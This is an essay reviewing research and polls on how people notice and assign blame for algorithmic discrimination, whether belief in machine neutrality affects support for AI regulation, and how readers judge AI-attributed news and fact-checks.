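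People seem to miss bias in a chatbot's answer mainly because they agree with the answer, and in a hiring program's recommendations mainly because they have little time and see too few cases. Believing that AI is neutral probably contributes, since doubts about its neutrality can weaken its influence, but there is little evidence that this belief is the main cause. People found bias most readily when researchers asked them to look for it or showed them a whole series of decisions with the true outcomes, but recruiters and chatbot users rarely get either kind of help.

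## How people assign blame when a machine discriminates

An auditor who adds up the results, or a reporter who obtains the data, sometimes discovers bias that a program's users missed. Suppose an auditor finds that the biased version of the screening program passed 60 applicants from group A and 30 from group B. If a personnel officer had produced the same figures, many people would suspect him of prejudice and be angry with him, but they may be less angry with a program.

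In 2022, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, reported eight studies with 3,978 participants in the United States, Canada and Norway. They proposed that people's reactions follow a path:

1. *Motive.* People see less prejudice in a machine than in a person, because they think it has less of a mind.
2. *Outrage.* Because they see less prejudice, the discrimination makes them less angry.
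3. *Liability.* They are also less inclined to hold the company responsible.

The gap in anger is called the algorithmic outrage deficit. Most of the studies used a story about AeonTech, an invented company that hired almost no women as software engineers. The cause was the first stage of hiring, which rated each application from one to five stars and systematically gave women fewer. Some participants read that a human HR specialist gave the ratings, and others that a self-learning AI system did. Amazon's experimental recruiting program, which the company scrapped, inspired the story.

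| Participants | What they rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Prejudiced motive (0–100) | 54 | 72 |
| 804 | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61 | 73 |
| 482 | Outrage at the company (0–100) | 65 | 60 |
| 241 | Negative view of the company (0–100) | 54 | 60 |
| 206 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage (1–7) | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 964 | Outrage (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 240 men | Company's liability for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 49 | 67 |

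All the differences are statistically significant except the one for outrage at the company, which is in the opposite direction. The remaining study compared two descriptions of an algorithm, with no human for comparison.

The 240 people in the top row also scored how objective the decision-maker was, meaning how far it relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. The algorithm averaged 51 and the human 25, even though everyone had just read that the ratings were systematically lower for women.

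People were moderately less outraged at the algorithm than at the HR specialist (*d* = 0.42). If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who read about the HR specialist would be angrier about 62% of the time. Outrage at the algorithm was still high, averaging 61 out of 100.

In two of the studies, the researchers recruited more people after the planned sample showed no significant difference in outrage. This weakens the evidence a little, even though they registered the extra recruitment in advance. Five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination all found an outrage deficit, with *d* between 0.26 and 0.80, which is reassuring. The smallest effect comes from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best guide to the general public.

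The deficit doesn't seem to be caused by ignorance of AI. Among the Norwegian technology workers, it was largest in those who said they knew the most about AI and absent in those who said they knew the least.

### Testing the role of motive

Bigman and colleagues first tested their explanation with a mediation analysis, which checks how much of a difference remains after adjusting for a possible cause. Outrage was 12 points lower for the algorithm than for the HR specialist, but the gap nearly disappeared after they adjusted for how much prejudice each participant saw in the decision-maker. This fits their explanation, but participants rated their outrage and the decision-maker's prejudice within minutes of each other, and someone who is already angry may be more willing to call the culprit sexist.

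Changing how prejudiced the algorithm seems is a better test. In the study with 964 people, some participants learned who had programmed it. When the programmers' company was known for treating women badly, average outrage was 5.83 out of 7, practically the same as for a human who discriminated (5.85). It was 5.52 with no information about the programmers, and 4.96 when they came from a company founded by women that paid both sexes equally. People were about as angry at a program as at a person once they had reason to think its makers' values had influenced it. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge, though, that some of that anger may have been aimed at the company rather than the algorithm.

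The study with no human decision-maker fits the theory less well. Some of its 801 participants were told that the algorithm was "just like a human being", with its own tastes and preferences, and the others that it was a tool that computes. Participants rated the humanlike version as more prejudiced, by 60 points to 46, but outrage was 52 for both. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more forgiving of humanlike machines, and that the two effects cancelled out. This may be right, but they had predicted that the humanlike version would cause more outrage.

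A separate team in China did find that people want to punish a humanlike algorithm more than an ordinary one. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports six experiments on how much people want to punish discrimination. In one, the average desire to punish was 5.52 for a human, 4.97 for a humanlike algorithm and 4.43 for an ordinary one, so making the algorithm humanlike closed half the gap. In another, telling people that the algorithm had free will closed more than half the gap. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the leniency toward algorithms to a perceived lack of free will rather than a perceived lack of prejudice. If either explanation is right, people may be less lenient toward a chatbot that talks about what it likes than toward a program that assigns star ratings.

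### Outcomes and intentions

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) compared how 5,904 Americans reacted to human and machine conduct in dozens of scenarios. Some scenarios involved discrimination against Hispanic, African American or Asian people in hiring, college admissions, pay and policing. Participants saw the humans as more intentional and more responsible for the result than the machines. They judged the humans' actions to be only slightly worse morally. The gap was widest for college admissions.

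Participants weren't generally lenient towards machines. When a car swerved to avoid a falling tree and seriously injured a pedestrian, they thought worse of a driverless car than of a human driver. Hidalgo and colleagues explain many of these differences by the principle that people judge machines by outcomes, but humans by both harm and intention. People excuse a human who causes an accident because he meant no harm, but they don't excuse a machine in the same way. A second principle is that people tend to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human's actions, but rate machines' intentions within a narrower range.

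If so, the outrage deficit depends on which human the machine is compared with. An HR specialist who keeps marking women down seems to do it deliberately. A manager who gives points for unbroken employment without realising that this excludes group B looks careless at worst, so people might be no angrier with him than with a program that did the same. The AeonTech story can't be used to test this because the human in it always seems to discriminate deliberately.

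However, the first principle doesn't cover every case. In the study with 964 people, every algorithm discriminated against the same women in the same way, yet outrage ranged from 4.96 to 5.83 depending on who had written the algorithm. People do consider intentions when they judge a machine, at least if someone tells them about the programmers.

All the AeonTech participants knew that discrimination had occurred. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, asked whether people see bias in unequal results at all. They found that people are less likely to see it when an algorithm produced the gender or racial disparity than when a human did. They explain this more by perceived consistency than by a lack of motive, because people think that algorithms, unlike humans, make decisions without regard to context. On this account, some discrimination by machines never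 causes outrage because people think the disparity is fair.

It is less clear whether discrimination by an algorithm, rather than a person, makes people think worse of the group that loses out. Bigman and colleagues asked 482 people whether men are statistically better than women at maths. Agreement averaged 20 out of 100 both when the algorithm had discriminated and when the HR specialist had.

Participants in the University of Toronto loan experiment judged the biased model more harshly than the credit analyst, perhaps because they saw which women had repaid. People who see only a disparity can assume that the task justified it.

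### Contrary and newer findings

The most direct contradiction comes from *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), one of whose authors also led the AeonTech research. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Surdel and colleagues presented this work as a conference poster, and the published abstract doesn't describe the scenarios.

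The AeonTech research suggests that the result could reverse if the scenario changed what people assume about the programmers or which human the algorithm is compared with. Participants who learned nothing about the programmers gave the algorithm a prejudice score between those for the sexist company and the egalitarian one, so a story that brings to mind an office full of men could raise the score. Bigman and colleagues also point out that people may not suspect a woman of prejudice against women, so an algorithm could easily look more sexist than a female recruiter. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation against the poster's results, and the conflict remains unresolved.

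Recent studies have not settled the question either. In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found weaker moral responses to discrimination by AI than by humans, whether it was based on education, age or gender. The differences were about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, larger than in most earlier research.

Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, got mixed results with a newer kind of system. They first found that AI-generated portraits of people in science and technology jobs showed almost exclusively white men. They then showed 495 people pictures labeled as the work of either AI or human creators. Pictures of college students seemed less biased with the AI label, but pictures of older people caused more outrage with it. A simple assumption that machines have no prejudice does not easily explain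 both results, because the label was the same in both cases.

### Whether the company escapes blame

An employer cares more about anger at itself than about anger at its software. Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at AeonTech before and after participants learned of the discrimination. Using an algorithm to screen applicants annoyed people in itself, so outrage started at 24 out of 100, compared with 11 when the company used an HR specialist. News of the discrimination then added 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the human. Bigman and colleagues emphasise the smaller increase for the algorithm, but the company ended up facing at least as much anger when it used the algorithm as when it used the HR specialist.

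When 241 people compared two companies side by side, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly more favorably. Using an algorithm also reduced the credit companies got for good outcomes. Companies that hired unusually many women received a positive rating of 51 if a human had screened the applicants and 42 if an algorithm had.

Public bodies do not seem to escape blame for discrimination by using an algorithm. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, a larger sample than in any of the AeonTech studies. Participants held public organisations just as responsible for algorithmic discrimination as for human discrimination. They assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside supplier had developed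 it. An agency that wants to avoid blame may therefore benefit more from buying its software from a supplier than from automating its decisions.

The evidence for the deficit looks stronger on legal liability, where the gap was 18 points (*d* = 0.61), but much of that gap comes from how the question was asked. Bigman and colleagues told participants that the lawsuit "requires showing intentional prejudice" and then asked whether the company was liable. Someone who thinks an algorithm can't be prejudiced *should* find less liability under that rule. The participants were all men, because the researchers wanted people whom the discrimination didn't affect. Participants didn't rate their outrage, so the result doesn't show that they found less liability because they were less angry.

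American law also allows claims that don't depend on intent, which Hidalgo and colleagues trace to the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. A jury in such a case doesn't need to look for prejudice in a machine. The deficit would matter more if applicants had to rely on claims of intent, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion moves in that direction.

People who blame the machine less may blame someone else more. According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people hold a person more responsible for a morally bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI rather than another human. A recruiter who forwards a program's biased recommendations could therefore get more blame than one who forwards a colleague's.

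Some people also blame the AI itself, which courts can't make pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. When the jurors were told that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked to divide the fault again, they often moved part of the AI's share to the victim or to the person who had used the AI, rather than to the company that deployed it. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

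None of these cases involved discrimination, and a rejected applicant has usually contributed less to the harm than a man who sends money to a fake kidnapper. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers, which also gives jurors less freedom to shift blame in discrimination suits.

### Victims of automated decisions

Nearly all of these participants were bystanders. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites research showing that the people a decision targets react differently from observers. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did, while the difference among women was smaller and narrowly missed significance. Bigman and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but it suggests that the outrage deficit may be smallest among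 the people discriminated against.

For *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Kim, Lee and Oh asked 604 Americans in August 2022 to think of a friend of another race and imagine that they both used the same automated services, for instance to apply for a loan. The friend always got the better result for half the participants, and the participant did for the other half. All participants then rated how "problematic" and "questionable" the result was on a scale from 1 to 7.

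| | Participant got the worse result | Friend got the worse result |
|---|---|---|
| **People of colour** | 5.36 | 4.89 |
| **White participants** | 4.69 | 5.37 |

People of colour questioned the result more when they lost out themselves than when a friend did, while the reverse was true of white participants. The white participants had all chosen a friend of colour, so they may have recognised a familiar kind of discrimination when the friend lost out, but blamed chance for their own bad result.

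Participants' suspicion also depended on the type of decision. They were most suspicious of higher insurance premiums, higher interest rates and recommendations of lower-paid jobs. One of the results they questioned least was an automated job interview that led to an offer for their friend but not for them, even though both had done equally well in the story. Employers can have many legitimate reasons to prefer one candidate, so a rejection is easier to explain away than a higher price for the same insurance.

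This experiment included only automated decisions, so it can't show whether victims would question a human more. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), a small study of job seekers who tried an AI recruiter, offers a clue. Many of them worried more about bias in human recruiters than in AI, and one said they wouldn't "take it personally" if an AI gave an unfair response. But participants were also willing to steer the AI towards fairer answers, and they could challenge it directly, which is rarely possible with a rejection email.

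No study seems to directly compare how often people appeal automated and human decisions of the same kind. People could appeal automated decisions either more or less often. A rejected applicant who thinks a program followed its rules may see no point in appealing, since she can't persuade a program. Another may appeal because no human has looked at her case yet.

### From anger to complaints, lawsuits and votes

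Bigman and colleagues worry that a lack of outrage could leave discrimination by machines unopposed, and they cite research in which outrage moves people to punish wrongdoers and join collective action. Their data give this only limited support. They asked the Norwegian technology workers whether the company should apologise publicly, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. The workers were less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, but their answers about what the company should do didn't differ significantly between the two. With 155 people in the analysis, the study could have missed a modest difference. Hu and colleagues, who also relied on what people said in questionnaires, found that the difference between AI and humans was at least as large for answers about moral behaviour as for moral responses overall.

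More anger doesn't reliably produce more action. Petrova (2025), in *Outrage at individual bigotry may undermine support for systemic racial justice*, describes research in which some White Americans who voiced outrage at a particular bigot became less motivated to support wider change, apparently because speaking out relieved their guilt. When a program discriminates, people have no bigot to denounce, so they may not get this relief. Similarly, Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people are willing to punish machines for wrongdoing but feel less strongly that justice has been done. It is unknown whether this leads them to look for another remedy or to give up.

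The scenarios are probably a better guide to jurors than to voters or plaintiffs, because a juror also hears a prepared account of what happened and then gives a verdict. But real jurors hear both sides, argue with each other, and have to apply the rule the judge gives them. Voting resembles the scenarios even less, since a voter weighs a story about a hiring program against everything else in an election.

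A few determined applicants with a lawyer can sue even if the average person isn't angry, and some have already come forward. An age-discrimination claim over automatic rejections was settled in 2023, and a complaint filed in 2024 alleges that a vendor's hiring assessments discriminate by race and disability. The greater obstacle may be that applicants don't know when a program has discriminated against them. Participants in these experiments learned straight away that a program had treated women or minorities worse, but a real applicant gets only a rejection and may never learn why.

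## Whether belief in neutral machines lowers support for regulation

Most voters never learn that a particular program has discriminated, so their views on regulation probably depend more on what they assume about AI in general. If believing that AI is neutral weakens the demand for oversight, people who believe this should want less control over AI than people who don't. That difference could exist even in a country where nearly everyone wants rules.

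American polls from 2026 contradict the stronger claim that the belief keeps the public from demanding rules at all. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults, conducted mostly in July. In that survey, 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. About 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. For each of five decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or parole, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised, and 45% to 54% would keep it out entirely. The sample was not random, though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

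Support is higher when a question doesn't offer light regulation as an alternative. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to some rules. Few people tell pollsters they oppose safety, so the 59% is probably a better guide to how many would back a demanding law.

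The demand for a human decision-maker also depends on the task. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 26% of adults would let AI translate for patients on its own, and another 52% would if a human did a final review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

We can't tell from these totals whether believing AI is neutral lowers demand for regulation. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 41% of Americans trusted AI not to discriminate. If that belief made each of them ten percentage points less likely to want strict regulation, national support would be only about four points lower than if nobody held it, and nobody could detect that difference in a total of 59%. Firm belief is also much rarer. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) reports from the same Gallup survey that 2% of adults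 *fully* trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions.

### A comparison of 32 countries

Ipsos also asked people in all 32 countries whether products and services should have to disclose their use of AI, and 80% agreed on average. These answers allow a rough test of the prediction. If it is right, support for disclosure should be lower in countries where more people think AI is impartial.

| Country | Trust AI not to discriminate | Want disclosure | Lowest possible share of those who trust AI who want disclosure |
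|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72% | 91% | 88% |
| Japan | 42% | 68% | 24% |
| Great Britain | 38% | 85% | 61% |
| 32-country average | 55% | 80% | 64% |

The prediction fits Indonesia and Japan badly, since Indonesians are far more trusting than the Japanese and also far more supportive of disclosure. Across all 32 countries, the correlation between the two answers is about 0.13, whereas a clearly negative one would have supported the prediction. With so few countries, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.23 to 0.46, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a weak one in either direction.

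But country averages can't show whether individuals who trust AI want disclosure less. Suppose that in Indonesia everyone who distrusts AI wants disclosure, along with 88% of those who trust it, and that in Japan the shares are 78% and 55%. These numbers reproduce the national figures in the table, and in both countries the people who trust AI want disclosure less, as predicted. Indonesia is still higher on both questions, because both groups there want disclosure more than their Japanese counterparts do. One could just as easily invent numbers in which people who trust AI want disclosure more. If people in a country tend to agree with survey statements, that would also raise both of its figures and could hide a negative relationship between individuals.

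The averages do set a minimum for the share of people who trust AI but still want disclosure. Out of every 100 Indonesians, 72 trust AI and 9 don't want disclosure. Even if all 9 are among the 72, the other 63 trust AI and want disclosure, which is 88% of those who trust it. The last column of the table gives this minimum for the other rows. In Britain, at least three in five people who think AI won't discriminate still want to be told when a product uses it.

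But disclosure is among the mildest controls a government could impose. Someone who thinks a program will treat her more fairly than a manager would has her own reason to want to know which one is deciding. The result might differ for a control that restricts what AI may do.

### Comparing individuals

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The table groups them by their general attitude to AI and omits the few who were unsure.

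| Attitude to AI | People | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

People who like AI are much less likely to want more regulation. Hardly any of them think there is too much, however, so liking AI seems to make people content with existing rules but not eager for fewer. A follow-up in June and July found that using AI makes much less difference than liking it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users said there was "too little" regulation.

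A positive attitude could reflect many things besides a belief that AI is impartial, such as finding it useful or not fearing for one's job. Politics also affects the answers. In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little". The question is about what the government has done, so it partly measures approval of a Republican administration. When Rutgers asked about strict regulation without mentioning the government's record, the parties were five points apart, at 62% and 57%.

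The Rutgers survey also shows that confidence in AI can change a lot without the parties diverging on regulation. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. At that point, most Republicans also wanted AI strictly regulated.

A German survey comes closer to testing belief in neutrality itself, because it covered both group bias and specific rules. In *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, Kieslich and Lünich (2024) surveyed 983 German citizens in summer 2023 about police software that identifies people in video footage, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Respondents rated their agreement with five statements, such as that the software "systematically puts certain groups of people at a disadvantage",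 and their trust in the decisions of AI systems and of the police. They also rated three possible rules: a ban, compulsory testing by an independent company before the police could use a system, and registration of every system in a public database.

The table gives standardised effects, so a figure of 0.41 means that people one standard deviation above average in perceiving discrimination were 0.41 standard deviations above average in supporting the rule, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis.

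| Rule | Perceived discrimination | Trust in AI | Trust in the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | +0.41 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Independent testing | +0.12 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Public registration | +0.15 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The results for a ban fit the prediction well, since people who saw the software as fair were much less likely to want it banned. Trust in AI also lowered support for a ban, and well over a third of that effect was associated with seeing less discrimination. This matches the concern that people who believe machines are neutral see less discrimination and therefore want less regulation.

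The same chain is very weak for testing and registration. Perceived discrimination made a small difference, and neither kind of trust had a statistically significant overall effect. This makes sense because people who think the software is fair have no reason to ban it, but they could still want a test to check. Kieslich and Lünich's questionnaire gave TÜV as an example of a testing company. TÜV also carries out Germany's compulsory car inspections, which people can support even if they think their own car is safe.

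The survey can't show that perceiving discrimination causes support for a ban. Someone who hates police surveillance may agree with any criticism of it, including that it discriminates. The respondents were also volunteers from a research panel, with an average age of 50, and don't represent the German population. The trust questions were about whether AI's decisions are correct and reliable, which is closer to accuracy than to impartiality.

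*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) has much better samples but no measure of perceived bias. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. In every country, average agreement that AI "requires regulation" was above the midpoint of the scale. Agreement was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among people who knew more about it. Political ideology, trust in technology firms and trust in government made no significant difference.

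The null result for trust in firms counts against a simple version of the prediction, that people who view AI's makers favourably see less need for rules. It is consistent with the German results for testing and registration. But the question was very general, and support for a ban might well have varied with trust.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented policies whose features vary at random. This shows how much each feature matters when people have to make trade-offs. People chose policies that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and the gap was wider among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable. The preference for government over company control was only about a quarter as large. For AI in the workplace, which would include a screening program, people had no clear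 preference between government and company control.

### Telling people about the risks

An experiment could settle which way the causation runs. Researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about group bias in hiring software, for example, check that this changed how impartial they thought AI was, and then ask everyone whether they support a law requiring audits. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites research in which support for rules tended to rise after people learned about specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination in automated decisions. This suggests that belief in neutrality lowers demand for regulation somewhat, but news of discrimination can also alarm people without changing how neutral they think machines are in general.

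Experiments on election campaigns show that demand for regulation can rise without any doubt about AI's neutrality. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans who read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters became more supportive of stricter oversight, of putting safety before innovation, and even of stopping AI development and use. The campaigns were at fault in these cases, so a participant could have thought that AI was a neutral tool and wanted stricter rules because anyone can use such a tool to lie.

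In one of the experiments, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in the control group supported a stop even though they had read nothing about deception.

Other kinds of information have had less effect. In an American study of facial recognition, people remained comfortable with narrowly tailored government uses even after reading negative information about its accuracy. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* found that participants already condemned algorithms that discriminated, and that additional context did not change their judgments of algorithms.

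In the outrage deficit research, Norwegian technology workers did not support an internal audit significantly less when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. But all of them had read about discrimination, so the experiment can't show what they would have wanted if they had still thought the program was fair.

### Reasons to want rules for an impartial machine

If believing that machines are neutral has only a small effect on people's support for most rules, the most likely explanation is that bias is only one of their reasons for wanting rules, and perhaps not the main one.

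In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. People who think of AI as a neutral tool have good reason to give the first answer and to want controls on whoever uses it.

A person can believe that a program treats every applicant alike and still doubt what its owner will do with the applicants' data. About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to a Quinnipiac University poll. In Verasight's survey, 43% said that regulations drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% said mainly to protect the public.

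*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. A program can replace a clerk just as easily whether or not it is biased.

*Privacy.* About half of adults told Yam and colleagues that AI would make patients' health information less secure.

In September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This fear has little to do with whether AI favours some groups over others, since a threat to human survival would endanger every group.

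Many people apparently expect AI to be less biased than humans but still want a human in charge. The hiring survey suggested this, and healthcare gives the clearest example. Pew Research Center (2023) found that most Americans see racial and ethnic bias in healthcare as a problem. Of these, 51% thought more use of AI would reduce the bias and 15% thought it would make it worse. Yet 60% of all adults said they would be uncomfortable with AI in their own care, and Yam and colleagues found the same percentage in 2026.

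### Asking more of machines than of people

People may also demand more explanation for a machine's decisions than for those of a human in the same job. Some philosophers see this as a double standard. A manager who rejects an applicant may say that she "wasn't the right fit", and he may not know his real reasons. Regulators don't usually require him to explain his thinking accurately. These philosophers argue that if a program is no harder to understand than the manager, requiring an explanation only for the program's decisions is unfair and could prevent the use of a program that makes better ones.

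Psychologists have suggested that people may see a machine's lack of explanation as a special problem because they wrongly believe that they understand human decisions better. On this view, when someone else makes a decision, people imagine how they would have made it and mistake this for an understanding of how the other person did. They find it harder to put themselves in the place of an algorithm, so they notice that they don't understand it.

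The belief that machines have no mind could both reduce and increase the demand for oversight. Someone who thinks a program has no feelings may infer that it has no prejudice, and so see less need to control it. But the same person may also find the program's reasons harder to imagine, and so want someone to explain them. In a survey, these two effects could cancel out, making it look as though the belief had no effect.

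Some poll results look like a double standard, since patients don't normally ask for the name and error rate of their radiologist. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 81% of Americans would want both AI and a human to read a medical scan, even if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Pew Research Center found that at least eight in ten want their provider to tell them when AI analyses scans, diagnoses conditions or explains lab results.

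Neither result proves that people are inconsistent. Two readers may catch mistakes that the better one would miss alone, and patients seek second opinions even when their doctor is good. To test for a double standard, pollsters would have to ask a comparable group whether a human expert with the same record needs a second reader.

There are also sound reasons to hold a program to a stricter standard than a manager. A prejudiced manager can reject only the people who apply to him, whereas a vendor can sell the same flawed scoring formula to hundreds of employers, and all of them might reject an applicant for the same reason. Nobody can question a program under oath, as they can a manager. These reasons hold even for people who think the average program is less biased than the average manager.

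### Supporting rules and pressing for them

People can tell a pollster they support regulation without treating it as a priority. Kieslich and Lünich cite surveys in which AI ethics was not on most Germans' agenda and most did not consider AI very relevant to how they vote. Belief in machine neutrality might affect how much priority people give regulation more than whether they say they support it. A voter who thinks hiring software is fair may agree that it should be audited, and so be counted in polls as a supporter of regulation, but she is unlikely to write to her representative about it or choose a candidate on that basis.

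People do act when they can see a particular harm. Kieslich and Lünich describe an automated system in Britain that set students' final exam grades. When many students got lower grades than before, they protested, and the authorities abandoned the system. The students didn't need a view on whether machines in general are neutral, because each could compare their grade with the one they had expected, and they all received their grades at about the same time.

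## How journalists and their readers treat AI as a source

The British students could compare the grade they received with their expected grade. Someone reading about a tax reform or a distant war usually has nothing to compare the report with, so she may judge it partly by its source. If she believes that machines are neutral, she should see less bias in a story when a machine appears to have written it. Reporters must also decide how far to trust AI when they use it for research, and their job includes investigating the machines that other people trust.

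### The same story under two bylines

Researchers use byline experiments to study how readers judge AI as a source. Participants all read the same text, but each is randomly shown a byline for either a journalist or an AI. They then rate the text's bias and credibility. Because only the byline varies, any difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from it.

*The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) reports an experiment with 820 Americans in July 2023. They read a story about the weather or the stock market, credited to either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions gave only figures, while others added a political claim, such as that President Biden's policies had lifted the market. If readers relied on the machine heuristic, they should have found the algorithm's story less biased,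 especially when it was political. But the average bias rating was 3.11 out of 7 for the algorithm and 3.22 for the human, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding a political claim didn't change the byline's effect on credibility.

When nothing drew readers' attention to the byline, only about half could later say whether a human or an algorithm had written the story, compared with about 98% of those who saw a notice about the author beforehand. People who had seen the notice found the algorithm's story less credible than the human's, while the others rated the two about equally.

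Most of these readers may not have held the stereotype, which would explain the result on bias. Waddell asked whether a story by an algorithm "must be objective" and "must be free of bias", and average agreement was 2.9 out of 7. The word "must" makes these statements hard to accept, but readers who reject them have little reason to see less bias under an algorithm's byline.

Some earlier experiments found that an automated byline made news on subjects such as abortion or refugees seem less biased or more credible, but a 2020 meta-analysis of 12 experiments found no overall difference in credibility. In the news-bot experiment by Jung and colleagues, belief in the machine heuristic predicted perceived bias, but the label did not. Stronger believers also rated the claim they had read as more accurate, and some of them had read a false claim.

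### What readers already think

Readers have opinions about an article's subject as well as about machines, and Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) studied both in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption*. They recruited 477 people and analysed the answers of the 394 who were for or against gender-neutral language, a divisive subject in Germany. Each person read an article of about 240 words that argued for one side and was labelled as written by either a journalist or a news algorithm. They then rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was.

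People rated an article about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale if they agreed with it. The byline made a difference of only 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Readers trusted articles they disagreed with about equally under either byline, although Wischnewski and Krämer had expected an algorithm's byline to increase trust in them because readers would find it harder to accuse a machine of having an agenda. The algorithm's byline reduced the influence of prior opinion only by lowering readers' trust in articles they agreed with.

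Belief in the machine heuristic affected how people responded to the byline. In the study, each extra point of belief raised trust by about 0.3 points when the author was an algorithm and 0.1 when it was a human. So the questionnaire seems to measure something specific to machines, not just a general tendency to trust.

Wischnewski and Krämer also conclude that readers trusted the human more once the analysis took these beliefs into account. This looks like a misreading, because the figure they rely on appears to describe a reader with a belief score of zero, on a scale that starts at one. The same analysis implies that readers with average beliefs trusted the human and the algorithm almost equally, and that readers with belief scores above about 4.3 out of 7 trusted the algorithm more.

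Impartiality should be especially valuable in a fact-checker, whose job is to settle disputes. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, showed 480 participants fact-checks from a human, an AI or the two working together. The AI and the human-AI team both evoked the machine heuristic more strongly than the human did. Byline experiments rarely demonstrate this effect, and Waddell looked for it without finding a significant one. But Zhang, Fang and Pan's participants rated the AI's fact-checks as lower in quality and had more negative attitudes towards them, while combining human and AI raised perceived quality. An AI label can apparently evoke the heuristic without making people think better of the work.

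The journal issue *AI, Media, and People* (2025), edited by Jeong-Nam Kim and Jaemin Jung, includes another experiment on fact-checkers, by Lan and colleagues. Readers were most willing to share corrections from humans and least willing to share fully automated ones. Readers prone to conspiracy theories initially trusted an AI checker more, perhaps because it seemed less partisan. That advantage faded once they realised that a machine had written the story they were reading. They may have preferred the idea of an impartial machine to a real one that contradicted them.

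The results for politics are also the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. In *AI in the Newsroom* (2026), a preregistered experiment, 1,261 Germans read about a fictional news outlet that relied on either generative AI or trained journalists. They trusted the outlet less when it relied on AI, particularly when it covered politics.

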